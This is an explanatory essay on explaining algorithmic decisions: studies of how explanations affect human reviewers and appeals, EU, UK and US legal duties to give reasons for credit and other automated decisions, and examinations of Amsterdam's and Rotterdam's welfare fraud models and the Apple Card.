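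Feedback may matter more than the type of explanation. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed 74 studies, comparing people working with an AI against the better of the people or the AI alone. The combination did 0.31 standard deviations worse when people got explanations but no feedback on which answers were right. It did about 0.3 better when they got both, though the margin of error includes zero. Only ten of the studies gave feedback and none assigned it at random, so something else about those studies could account for the difference.

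The result is plausible, since people can learn which explanations accompany mistakes only if they find out which answers were wrong. A lender would struggle to give its loan officers this feedback, because they may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays and never learn whether the people they refused would have repaid.

### Reviewers who must catch mistakes

Early experiments gave little reason to expect explanations to help reviewers. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that simple, visible models did not help people catch large mistakes. A 2023 trial in the medical journal *JAMA* found that image explanations did not protect clinicians from a biased model. The 2021 result counts against Rudin's expectation that a readable formula will make faults obvious. However, the researchers who noticed the asthma term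 in the pneumonia model were examining the model itself, which is a different task from checking its predictions one by one.

An explanation doesn't help a reviewer if it makes wrong advice as persuasive as right advice. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found this effect with explanations written by a language model. Without explanations, people followed correct predictions more often than incorrect ones, so they could already tell the two apart to some extent. Adding explanations increased reliance on incorrect predictions at least as much as on correct ones, and accuracy did not improve.

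Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, in *Unveiling the hidden layer* (2026), tried to find out why. They asked 200 people to judge whether used cars were worth more than $15,000, with advice from a model that the researchers had manipulated to make some clear errors. About half the participants also saw SHAP explanations, which made the model seem more transparent. People who found it more transparent trusted its competence more and held it more responsible for the outcome. Those with either attitude were more likely to abandon a correct first answer for the model's wrong one.

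This account of how explanations could backfire is believable, but the evidence for it is weak. The researchers randomised only the explanations. They measured trust and responsibility in a survey after the task, when people who had followed the model may have reported more trust because they had followed it. Multiplying the estimated effects at each step also implies that the explanations had only a tiny effect on how often people followed wrong advice.

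Some participants in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) said they treated logical fallacies in an explanation as a sign that the decision was unreliable. Overall, though, participants who used the explanations more tended to rely on the system more, while those who used the underlying evidence tended to rely on the system less. This suggests that reviewers should also see the evidence, although the correlations are small and don't show which behavior led to the other.

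*Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (2026) reports that 42 people improved on a deliberately weakened model, with an average error of 99 compared with the model's 121. It made no difference whether they explored the explanations in a conversation or through fixed questions and answers. Because the study compared only these two ways of presenting explanations, it can't show how well people would have corrected the model without any explanations.

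Reviewers with professional training can also compare a model's reasons with their own. Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026), in *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, trained a network to predict from court documents whether the European Court of Human Rights had found a violation, and used two methods to extract the passages behind its predictions. The extracted passages scored well on sufficiency and comprehensiveness, the deletion measures from the previous section. For ten cases, one legal expert picked out the passages that supported a violation, and another assessed these along with the passages from the two methods. The network's apparent reasons differed substantially from the experts'.

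This test was small, with ten cases and a single assessor. The extraction methods may also have worked despite the disagreement. If the network relies on legally irrelevant passages, a faithful explanation should look wrong to a lawyer, which would alert a reviewer to the problem. A method that chose only passages lawyers approve of could hide it.

### What an explanation can prove to a refused applicant

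Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, ask on what grounds a lender should, by its own standards, reverse a refusal. A refusal can be wrong about the person, if that applicant would have repaid. It can also be wrong on the facts, if people with the same features repay often enough to clear the lender's cut-off. For example, if a lender requires a 50% chance of repayment and a third of people like the refused applicant repay, the refusal is right on the facts but wrong about one such person in three.

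The paper argues that three common kinds of explanation, even combined with sound common sense, prove at most that the model makes a mistake about someone similar.

A counterfactual explanation can show that a slightly different application would have been approved, but not whether the refusal was wrong. In a German credit dataset, a decision tree refused someone who had asked for a loan of 1,344 but would have approved a request for 1,382. Requests this similar should get the same answer, so the tree is wrong about one of them, but perhaps it should have refused both. The researchers had deliberately overfitted this tree, and it was right 68% of the time, while approving everyone would have been right about 70% of the time. But even a perfect model treats some near-identical people differently if it has a cut-off. The invented lender would refuse the applicant at an income of 4.39 and approve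 at 4.40, with the other features unchanged.

LIME gave the loan amount a positive weight for the same German applicant, which implies that asking for a larger loan makes someone a safer borrower. If LIME's linear model fits closely enough, a weight in the wrong direction proves that some of the original model's estimates for similar applicants are wrong. But the decision may still be right. Suppose a small rise in income would increase an applicant's true chance of repaying from 33% to 35% but lower a network's estimate from 20% to 18%. The network is wrong about the effect of income, but all four figures are below 50%, so a lender that requires at least a 50% chance of repayment would be right to reject the applicant either way.

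An anchor is a set of conditions under which the model's decision almost never changes for similar cases. The invented lender refuses anyone with a debt ratio of at least 0.5 and at least two missed payments if their income is below 4.4. In the German data, one anchor covered 83 past cases, all of which the model refused. A rule of thumb that people with enough savings should get long loans applied to ten of them. If the rule is correct, the model was wrong about those ten, but not necessarily about the other 73.

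The argument is weaker for anchors than for the other two, because the paper's counterexample involves a person whom the rule of thumb doesn't cover. An applicant who did meet a correct rule could show that their refusal was wrong, but would hardly need the anchor to do so, since the rule and the refusal would be enough.

Freiesleben and colleagues also set aside ethical objections to a decision, such as discrimination, which a counterfactual can expose even when the prediction is accurate.

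### Evidence that could overturn a refusal

The paper proposes three other kinds of evidence. The first is disagreement among equally good models. Suppose the lender retrains its model 100 times by the same procedure, varying choices such as the random seed, and 30 versions approve the applicant while 70 refuse. Either the 30 approvals or the 70 refusals are wrong, so a version picked at random has at least a 30% chance of being wrong about this applicant. Freiesleben and colleagues want lenders to tell applicants about such disagreement.

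It seems right to tell applicants this figure, but it doesn't show that the refusal was wrong. It can never exceed 50%, and it is 30% whether 30 of the 100 versions approve or 70 do, although an applicant with 70 approvals has a far better case. When most versions agree with the refusal, the count supports the lender. Disagreement is a good reason for a person to review the decision, and perhaps to reverse it if most versions would approve. Agreement doesn't prove much, because 100 models trained on the same faulty records can share a mistake.

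An applicant has a much stronger case when the recorded feature values are wrong, because a lender that trusts its model has to accept the model's output for the correct facts. Suppose one of the two missed payments was a bank's error, and the applicant earns 3.2 instead of the recorded 3, which also lowers the debt ratio to about 0.47.

| Correction | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.7 | refusal |
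| One missed payment instead of two | −0.1 | refusal |
| Income of 3.2 instead of 3 | −0.5 | refusal |
| Both | 0.1 | approval |

The lender would reject both complaints if it considered them separately. The applicant needs to see all the recorded inputs and to run corrected values through the model, which the paper calls what-if access. Such a query is a counterfactual, so the case against explanations is narrower than the paper's title suggests. A counterfactual can show whether a proven error changed the decision, although it can't prove that a record is wrong.

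Neglected evidence is facts the model never considered. The applicant might show that both payments failed while they were in hospital and that they have since paid the money. If 60% of borrowers with that history repay, compared with a third of everyone who has the same three features, the lender should approve. In practice, the lender probably has no figures for hospital stays. Freiesleben and colleagues accept that the lender and the applicant would have to negotiate. The lender would also have to allow for applicants' tendency to mention only the facts that help them.

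The paper offers a proof that using more evidence never increases the expected number of wrong decisions, but this holds in general only for a cut-off of 50%. Suppose a lender requires an 80% chance of repayment, and 100 applicants each seem to have an 85% chance. The lender approves them all, and 15 default. New evidence then shows that half of them have a 95% chance and half have 75%. The lender now refuses 50 people, of whom 37 or 38 would have repaid, and about 40 decisions turn out wrong instead of 15. (The lender may still prefer this, because an 80% cut-off treats one default as badly as four lost customers.)

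Appeals mostly avoid this problem, because only refused applicants submit new evidence, and approving someone whose chance really is above 80% will be right far more often than refusing them. The case for letting applicants add evidence therefore holds despite the gap in the proof.

### When fewer people appeal

This evidence can help only people who challenge the decision, and an explanation may affect whether they do. ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, a press release from November 2026, describes an experiment in which researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin asked 859 UK adults to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. On a seven-point scale, confidence that the process was reliable averaged 2.82 without an explanation and 4.22 with one. Intention to appeal averaged 5.26 without an explanation,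 4.46 when participants learned how the AI worked, and 4.33 when they learned how it had reached its recommendation.

People given an explanation still leaned towards appealing, since the middle of the scale is 4. More troublingly, a description of how the AI worked had nearly as much effect as an explanation of the recommendation itself. A general description does not let people check their own ruling, so most of the drop in willingness to appeal probably did not come from people discovering that their case was weak. The researchers attribute much of the gain in trust to people feeling that the court had treated them with respect.

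This fits older research on courts. Ansems, Van den Bos and Mak (2023) found that people who had experienced a fair procedure trusted judges more and were less inclined to protest the ruling. The effect on trust was weaker, and not statistically significant, among people who strongly attributed the outcome to external causes.

Whether fewer appeals are good depends on which ones disappear. Suppose a lender refuses 1,000 people, 100 of them wrongly, and half of those refused would appeal if they got no explanation. These figures and those in the other two rows are invented.

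| | Appeals against the 100 wrong refusals | Appeals against the 900 right refusals |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 50 | 450 |
| An explanation that reassures everyone | 40 | 360 |
| An explanation that helps people judge their own case | 70 | 270 |

The reassuring explanation spares 90 people a hopeless appeal and saves the lender the cost of hearing them, but it also leaves ten more wrong refusals unchallenged. Later applicants may lose too, because an appeal can expose a fault that affects many other files. A lender that wants fewer complaints could be satisfied with reassurance, and the total number of appeals would not show whether more wrong refusals were going unchallenged. The Dublin experiment can't show this either, because participants had no way to know whether the imagined ruling was right.

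An experiment with real stakes could settle this. Participants would do a paid task, and an automated rule would use a record of their work to decide who gets a bonus. Half of the people refused would be refused because of an error the researchers had deliberately put in their record. The researchers would randomly give each person no explanation, a general description of the system, a list of SHAP reasons, a counterfactual, or the full record with what-if access. Anyone could appeal at a small cost, and once the study ended, everyone would get any bonus they had earned.

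The reviewers who heard the appeals would also receive randomly chosen materials, and half of the reviewers would learn after each case whether they had been right. The researchers would then compare how many wrong and right refusals people appealed, and how many of each the reviewers reversed. They would need nearly 400 wrongly refused people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 50% to 40% in the share who appealed. If SHAP reasons reduced appeals against wrong refusals while the full record increased them, a lender that sent applicants only a list of reasons could not credibly claim to help them contest its decisions.

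## What the law requires organisations to explain

In many places, the law sets a minimum for what a lender must tell the people it refuses, even if the lender would prefer to send a reassuring letter. The main rules require reasons, records or a human reviewer. None of them mentions Shapley values or attribution graphs, so organisations must work out what kind of tracing would help them comply.

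### When a score counts as a decision

Two articles of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) matter most for a refused applicant. Article 22 restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. An organisation may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it or the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can ask for human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) lets the applicant request "meaningful information about the logic involved".

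Many lenders buy scores from a credit bureau, which makes it less clear who decided whether to lend. In a German case, a lender refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a private company that scores consumers. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It said its customers made the actual decisions.

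The CJEU (2023), the EU's highest court, held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse consumer loans in almost all cases. If only the bank's refusal had counted as a decision, OQ could have been left without an explanation, because SCHUFA would have had no duty to explain a decision it hadn't made and the bank generally wouldn't have had the information. The ruling addresses this example of Bovens's problem of many hands by giving the duty to the company that knows the method.

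The CJEU also read Article 22 as a prohibition that applies even if nobody invokes it, so a bureau like SCHUFA needs a legal basis for its scores. German law allows lenders to use scores only if the data behind them are demonstrably relevant under a scientifically recognised statistical method. This requirement applies to the whole model, so a company could meet it without explaining any single score. The German court doubted that this law was a valid basis for producing scores, and the CJEU left that question to the German court.

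The ruling doesn't define "strongly". *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) cites guidelines from European data protection authorities that require human involvement to be more than "a token review". If a loan officer really weighed the score against other evidence, Article 22 would not apply, and the right to an explanation might not either. A lender might find it easier to hire reviewers than to explain a deep network. Since there is little evidence that reviewers catch a model's mistakes, applicants could lose the explanation and gain little from the review.

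### What counts as an explanation

The CJEU's judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) gives the most detailed account of what an explanation must contain. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her as not creditworthy. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", but the score it showed her suggested that her credit was very good.

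An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this information was inadequate. Vienna's city council, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the company had complied, although it had told CK nothing new. She went to a second court, which appointed an expert. The expert thought she needed the data about her, the formula, the value she got for each factor, and the intervals within which different data got the same value. To let her check this, the company would also have to list scores that it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

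The CJEU held that CK had "a genuine right to an explanation" of both the mechanism and its result. Even if the calculation is complex, the company must concisely and intelligibly describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that she can understand which of her data it used. The explanation is meant to let her contest the decision, which she can't do properly without knowing the reasons for it.

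The CJEU ruled that a company can't meet this duty just by handing over a complex formula or a detailed description of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible. A bank that uses a deep network therefore couldn't comply by sending an applicant the network's parameters, and a raw attribution graph would probably fail too. The invented lender's one-line formula is simple enough that it might pass if the lender added the applicant's own figures and a plain description.

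The CJEU suggested that it could be enough to tell the person how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. This is very close to the counterfactual explanations that Wachter and colleagues proposed in 2017. The invented lender could write that it would have approved the loan at a debt ratio of 0.325. But the CJEU left the Austrian court to decide whether such an answer was enough for CK. A single counterfactual seems too little for the loan applicant, because it wouldn't show that the lender had also used missed payments.

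The words "actually applied" make faithfulness a legal requirement. The CJEU said if the real assessment differed from the equally weighted score that CK saw, the company would have to explain the difference. By the same reasoning, a lender shouldn't explain a refusal using a model that imitates its network but would have approved the applicant. The judgment sets no test of faithfulness, so a lender could pick whichever test its explanations pass. The CJEU also didn't adopt the expert's list or say whether people must be told how much each factor counted.

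Dun & Bradstreet had argued that its method was a trade secret. The CJEU accepted that trade secrets and other people's personal data can limit what someone gets to see, but held that a company may not decide this itself. It must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in each case and may order full or partial disclosure. The CJEU also held that EU law rules out a blanket exclusion like Austria's, which generally denied access whenever it would reveal a trade secret.

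This arrangement suits deep models fairly well, because the applicant gets a short account and an expert body can examine its basis. Article 58 of the GDPR already lets authorities demand any information they need for their work. That power should include running cases through the model, which Bordt and colleagues think an examiner needs to be able to do.

Rijo reports that an Austrian court applied the judgment in May 2025 and gave a credit agency four weeks to supply a proper explanation. By then, CK's dispute over €10 a month had continued for more than five years after her first victory. Few people would persist that long, so the right will have little effect unless authorities also enforce it without waiting for individuals to bring cases.

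### Newer EU rules on credit and high-risk AI

Article 18(8) of the EU's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive, which has applied since 20 November 2026, covers any assessment of creditworthiness that involves automated processing of personal data, even if the lender adds a human reviewer. The consumer can ask for a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. They can also give their own view and have the lender review the refusal. The directive covers most consumer loans up to €100,000 but not mortgages.

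A lender that uses a deep network can comply only if an employee can explain what the network did, which in practice means using attributions or counterfactuals. The review may help the applicant more than either of these, as long as the reviewer can correct the inputs and rerun the model.

The EU's AI Act classes most systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Three of its articles concern tracing:

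- Article 12 requires a high-risk system to log events automatically while it runs. A deep network can do this as easily as a regression.
- Article 13 requires the provider to make the system transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret the output and use it properly. This helps a lender question its software supplier, but gives the applicant nothing directly.
- Article 86 lets an affected person ask the organisation for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. It applies only where other EU law doesn't already give that right.

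Organisations must generally keep the logs for at least six months. This minimum wouldn't help the applicant in the earlier example who complained a year after the refusal, unless another law required the lender to keep the logs longer.

These duties have also been postponed. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amendment dated 8 July, attributes the postponement to delays in preparing technical standards and national supervision. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems will now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists credit assessment among the affected uses. The European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that only one of the promised standards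 had appeared by then.

The postponement clearly covers Articles 12 and 13. Article 86 is in a different chapter, so a lawyer could argue that it has applied since August 2026. But Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, so people probably cannot rely on it until the rules that classify those systems apply.

The amendment did not postpone the GDPR or the credit directive, so European applicants already have the rights that matter most to them. The European Commission has separately proposed changes to the GDPR. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* describes these changes as still under negotiation.

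### The fine on Uber

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000, mainly for breaking Article 22. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* traces the case to complaints from 171 French drivers about incidents between 2018 and 2022. Uber's software had automatically suspended drivers' accounts when it flagged suspected fraud or when customer ratings were too low, and permanently closed some accounts when ratings stayed low. Drivers lost their income from Uber while their accounts were blocked. The authority also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about these decisions.

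*Automated decisions* (2026), by the French data protection authority CNIL, describes a "complete absence of human intervention". Uber disputes this. Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* quotes a company spokesperson who called the fine disproportionate and said that Uber's policies include human reviews. The European Data Protection Board reported on 8 October that Uber had stopped the violations and appealed, and that no court had made a final decision.

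The authority's main finding didn't depend on how any model worked. A rule that suspends every driver whose rating falls below a fixed number would be easy to read and explain, but would still break Article 22 if nobody reviewed the suspensions and no exception applied. Uber's best evidence would be records showing that someone with the power to keep an account open had reviewed each case.

### The United Kingdom's safeguards

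According to Rijo, Articles 22A to 22D replaced Article 22 in the UK's version of the GDPR on 5 February 2026. British law now generally permits significant automated decisions, rather than starting from a prohibition, but sets stricter limits when the decision uses sensitive data such as health or ethnicity. The organisation must tell people about the decisions, let them make representations and contest the outcome, and provide human intervention if they ask for it.

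A lender could provide most of this without tracing anything inside its model, because the safeguards are mainly procedural. The CJEU's 2025 judgment doesn't bind British courts, but they may take it into account. If those courts read "information about the decision" narrowly, a refused applicant could have a right to contest the refusal but too little information to do it well.

### Reasons for refusal in the United States

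American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since long before deep learning. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender must generally notify an applicant of a refusal within 30 days. It must either state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. The lender can't just say that the applicant failed to reach the required score. The duty applies whether a person, a scorecard or a network made the decision, and applicants can sue a lender that breaches it.

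The official commentary on Regulation B says that giving an applicant more than four reasons is unlikely to help. It also requires the reasons to describe the factors the lender actually scored, even if the applicant would not see how they relate to creditworthiness. But the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. The reasons on the regulation's sample form include insufficient income, too much debt relative to income, and late payments, so the invented lender could fill in its notice by ticking boxes.

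The commentary describes two acceptable methods for choosing the reasons. A lender can find the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average, either for all applicants or for those who only just passed. Other methods are acceptable if they give substantially similar results. The law therefore narrows the choice of baseline, which attribution methods leave open. Suppose the people who only just pass have, on average, an income of 3.1, a debt ratio of 0.4 and 1.5 missed payments, which gives them a score of 0.05.

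| Compared with | Income | Debt ratio | Missed payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | −0.5 | −0.8 | −0.9 |
| Applicants who only just pass | −0.05 | −0.4 | −0.3 |

The lender may use either row. Missed payments come first in one row, while in the other the debt ratio comes first and income hardly counts. A baseline of zeros would be harder to defend because it counts this applicant's income in their favour.

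Both methods assume that each factor has its own score, as on a scorecard. A deep network doesn't score factors separately, so the lender has to compute attributions and show that they describe the network. FinRegLab's tests suggest that well-chosen SHAP software can produce plausible reasons from a large network that uses ordinary credit data. If the features are correlated, retraining may reorder the reasons, but the notice has to describe the model that refused the applicant. Giving reasons is much harder when a language model reads free-text applications, because someone has to turn scores for hundreds of word fragments into a specific and accurate reason.

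In a 2022 circular, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, stated that a lender may not use a complex algorithm if that prevents it from giving specific and accurate reasons. It added that lenders that rely on post-hoc explanations must be able to validate them, which may not be possible for less interpretable models. In a 2023 circular, it warned lenders against simply choosing the closest reason on the sample form. For example, if an algorithm refused someone because of their profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be an acceptable reason.

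The bureau withdrew both circulars in May 2025, along with many other guidance documents. The statute and the regulation still require specific reasons, so the withdrawal doesn't excuse a lender that can't say why its network refused someone. Lenders no longer have a clear statement of how the regulator would apply the duty to such networks, and applicants may reasonably expect less enforcement.

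Two states will add broader rules on 1 January 2027. California's rules will let people ask how a business used automated technology to reach a significant decision about them, including the logic behind the output. Colorado's SB 26-189 provides for notice after an adverse decision, correction of wrong data and human review, and the state has already adopted rules for it.

### What bank supervisors expect

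The rules described so far mostly serve the person affected, whereas bank supervisors want to know whether a model is sound. For 15 years, the main American guidance on this was a letter known as SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2, replaced it on 17 April. The Federal Reserve issued the new guidance jointly with two other federal bank regulators, and the three expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

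SR 26-2 describes good practice in checking models. Before using a model, a bank would normally test it and examine its assumptions and data. Afterwards, it would compare the model's predictions with actual outcomes and watch for declining performance. Independent experts with the authority to force changes would challenge the work, and the bank would keep an inventory of its models and adequate documentation. For models whose theory is hard to evaluate, the Federal Reserve suggests interpretability measures or comparison with other models. A bank could therefore satisfy its supervisors about a deep network without interpreting its internal workings, much as London would approve a drug because it had been well tested.

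The same expectations apply to models bought from vendors, even when the vendor keeps the code and data secret. The bank should still understand a model's design and performance, and keep checking that it works.

But the guidance is not enforceable. Regulators will not criticise a bank merely for ignoring it, although they can still act if poor control of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. The guidance also excludes generative AI and agentic AI, which carries out tasks on its own, because both are new and changing quickly. Banks must choose suitable controls for these themselves. The guidance therefore covers a neural network that only predicts default, but not a chatbot that advises customers on mortgages. This seems the wrong way round, because the chatbot is harder to test and replay, and so needs outside standards more.

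### What each kind of tracing can supply

No single kind of tracing would meet all of these demands.

| Kind of tracing | Where it helps most | What it can't supply |
|---|---|---|
| A readable model | Any duty to give reasons | Permission to let the model decide alone |
| Feature attribution | The principal reasons under Regulation B | Proof that the scores are faithful |
| Counterfactuals | The change in data that the CJEU suggested | A full list of the data used or the main reasons |
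| Training-data attribution | Checks on whether the data were suitable | Reasons that an applicant can use |
| The network's internal computation | An investigation of a suspected hidden cause | A concise explanation for each person |
| Records and tests | Logging, human review and SR 26-2 | The reasons for one refusal |

American law requires the main reasons for a decision, while the CJEU suggested telling people what change would have altered the result. In the loan example, the two approaches identify different features, so a lender should send both explanations, along with the recorded facts. The credit directive requires a comprehensible explanation, which is a good reason to do so.

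None of these rules requires a score for each training example. Past borrowers' records are also other people's personal data, so under the CJEU's approach a lender that wanted to withhold them would have to submit them to an authority or court. Górski proposes a justification built from facts and rules. This would cover much of what an applicant needs, but it would satisfy the CJEU only if the lender had actually applied those rules.

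No rule requires a lender to trace a network's internal features. The CJEU requires concise answers, so an attribution graph would be a poor way to explain a decision to an applicant. An authority might still want one if it suspected that the reasons in a lender's letter were not those the lender had applied, though rerunning the model on an altered application would be an easier first test.

A lender with a table of ordinary financial facts can meet these duties with a readable model, or with boosted trees and exact attributions that it has checked. The duties are much harder to meet with a large language model that refuses applicants by itself on the basis of free text. EU law doesn't excuse a lender because its model is complex, and American law still requires specific reasons, but current methods can't reliably show that the reasons in the refusal letter are the ones that caused the model's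 decision. Until they can, a lender would be safer using the language model only to extract facts, such as dates of employment, which the applicant can check before a simpler model scores them.

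## What examinations of deployed systems found

The invented lender always has access to its model, records and past applicants. People who examine real systems usually have access to only some of these, which limits what they can find out.

### Amsterdam's readable model

Amsterdam wanted a model to flag welfare applications that an investigator should check. Investigators can demand bank statements and visit people's homes, so a wrong flag does harm even if the city pays the benefit in the end. The city built its model, Smart Check, as an explainable boosting machine, whose curves people can read. It used 15 features, including the applicant's assets, earlier benefit claims and number of addresses on file, and left out sex, nationality and age. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to an investigator. The city promised in a public register that the algorithm would make clear which data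 had led to a flag.

Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, asked Amsterdam for its welfare model's code and documents in 2023, and the city complied at once. Privacy law stopped the city from sharing applicants' records, so it ran the journalists' tests itself and sent back totals for each group of applicants. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) adds that the city had trained the model on 3,400 past investigations.

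Before using Smart Check on live cases, the city tried it on applications from 2021 and 2022. Experts then reinvestigated the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants.

| Original model | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
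| Wrong flags, as a share of all flags | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse on the first three measures, but a flag on a Dutch applicant was more often a mistake, so it treated Dutch applicants worse on the last. A model generally can't equalise all four measures when the groups differ in how often their applications really need investigating. The city chose to equalise the share of each whole group that the model wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread needless investigations evenly.

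To do this, the city reweighted past cases and retrained the model. It gave less weight to cases of people with non-Western nationality if their applications had needed investigating and more if they hadn't, and did the reverse for people with Western nationality. Most of the gap disappeared, and in internal tests the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the gap in the last row of the table grew, and so did the gap between parents and other applicants, which the city had not checked.

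In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 live applications through the new model. It flagged more people than caseworkers had and was hardly better at finding the applications that needed investigating. It also wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, which reversed the original bias.

The extra flags probably came from a cut-off that was too low, since more than half of the training cases had the label "investigation worthy", while caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in practice. Nobody has explained the reversed bias. The curves can't explain it, because they show how the model turns facts into a score, and whether a flag is wrong depends on what an investigator then finds. Chance may have played a part. If the model wrongly flagged 98 of 800 men and 120 of 800 women, the rate for women would be 22% higher, but chance alone would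 produce a gap at least that large about 11% of the time.

In November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the official responsible for social affairs, told the city council that he was stopping the pilot. He later said he would have found it very difficult to justify an algorithm with so much bias. His staff had wanted another year to improve it. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 on the consultancy Deloitte.

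This comes close to accountability as Bovens defines it, since an official explained himself to a body that could question him. But council members had learned of the project only in the month the city planned to launch it. In March 2022, a committee of benefit recipients and their advocates had called for an end to the experiment, arguing that it was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The city had taken some of the committee's earlier advice, including leaving out age, but went ahead anyway.

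The city dropped the model because it wrongly flagged women and Dutch applicants more often, then went back to relying on caseworkers. The city's own tests had shown that caseworkers also wrongly flagged both groups more often.

The city also hadn't kept everything it needed to reproduce its own work, even though it had set out to be transparent. It couldn't recreate its original split between training and test data, and some of its figures for the retrained model differed from those in its bias report.

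### Rotterdam's 500 trees

Rotterdam's fraud model was much harder to interpret. It used 315 features and added up the outputs of 500 decision trees, each with up to nine questions. Between 2017 and 2021, the city used it to rank about 30,000 welfare recipients and investigated around 1,000 of the highest-scoring recipients each year.

Lighthouse Reports spent nearly two years obtaining the code, the list of features and finally the trained model. The city refused to release the training data but accidentally included it, without names, in a file of charts. The journalists had by then contacted dozens of other cities, and none gave them this much. *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms* (Feathers, 2023) also stresses how much depended on that accident.

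Once the journalists had the model, they could test a feature's effect without reading the trees or computing attribution scores. For sex, they made two copies of the training data, changed everyone to a man in one and to a woman in the other, and ran both through the model. Everything else stayed the same, so any difference in the scores came from that feature. The women were 1.25 times as likely as the men to be placed in the high-risk group. When the journalists changed the features that measured Dutch skills, people with poor Dutch were about 2.2 times as likely to be placed in that group as people with good Dutch.

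This test separates the effect of a feature from the effects of correlated features. In the unchanged data, women's scores were on average 0.01 higher than men's, but changing only sex made a difference of almost 0.02, so other features had offset part of the effect of sex. Parents were over-represented in the high-risk group by a factor of almost 1.7, but making everyone in the data a parent of one child gave a factor of only 1.09. Most of the difference for parents therefore came from features associated with parenthood, such as past relationships.

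The model's scores for the youngest welfare recipients also rested on very few training cases. Age was by far the most important feature, and younger people got higher scores. People under 27 made up about 7% of recipients but only 0.4% of the training data (52 people). The journalists found this by counting, without any training-data attribution.

They could show that the model treated groups differently, but without the results of the past investigations, they couldn't show that it was wrong more often about some groups than others. Some of their altered profiles also described people who were unlikely to exist, such as someone over 60 with a young child, and marginal SHAP can produce the same kind of unlikely combination.

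Rotterdam's code included a script to check for over-represented groups, but the city confirmed that it hadn't used the script. The city says similar internal checks later found bias it couldn't remove, and it put the model on hold in 2021, well before the journalists published their findings. It accepted those findings and promised a more transparent replacement. Few people under investigation knew that an algorithm had selected them, so they had little chance to contest the selection. For some people, small errors had led to benefit cuts or large repayments.

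The two-copy test works as well on a model made of 500 decision trees as on one simple enough to read. For outside examiners, having the model mattered more than being able to read it. A short list of features did help in Amsterdam, where benefit recipients could argue about which features it should include.

### Complaints about the Apple Card

In November 2019 a technology entrepreneur complained on Twitter that his Apple Card credit limit was 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. Goldman Sachs, which issued the card, made the credit decisions, and a customer service agent couldn't explain the difference to him.

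The *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021) describes how the New York State Department of Financial Services checked for sex bias in the card's credit decisions. The department ran a regression on the issuing bank's data for nearly 400,000 New York applicants and found that women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar outcomes. It also asked the bank to explain its decision about each person who had complained to the department. In every case the bank could name the factors, such as credit score, debt, income or missed payments, and the decisions appeared to follow its credit policy. Spouses who shared their finances often had different credit records, for example because only one of them was named on the mortgage.

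The department found no evidence of unlawful discrimination, either deliberate or through a neutral policy with unequal effects. It needed stored data to reach this conclusion, because one couple's credit limits could not have settled the matter. But the published report includes no coefficients, margins of error or full list of the characteristics held equal, so a reader can't tell how small a gap the regression would have detected. The regression also depended on accurate records, and the department cites a federal study which found that 5% of consumers' credit reports had errors serious enough to raise their borrowing costs. The department accepts that income and credit history reflect past discrimination, which a comparison of people with equal records leaves out.

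According to Banking Dive, the department called the decisions "explainable", but the bank had not explained them to the people who complained. The law required the bank to give reasons only for refusals, not for low credit limits. The bank raised two women's limits within days of the public complaints and dropped a rule that made customers wait six months to appeal.

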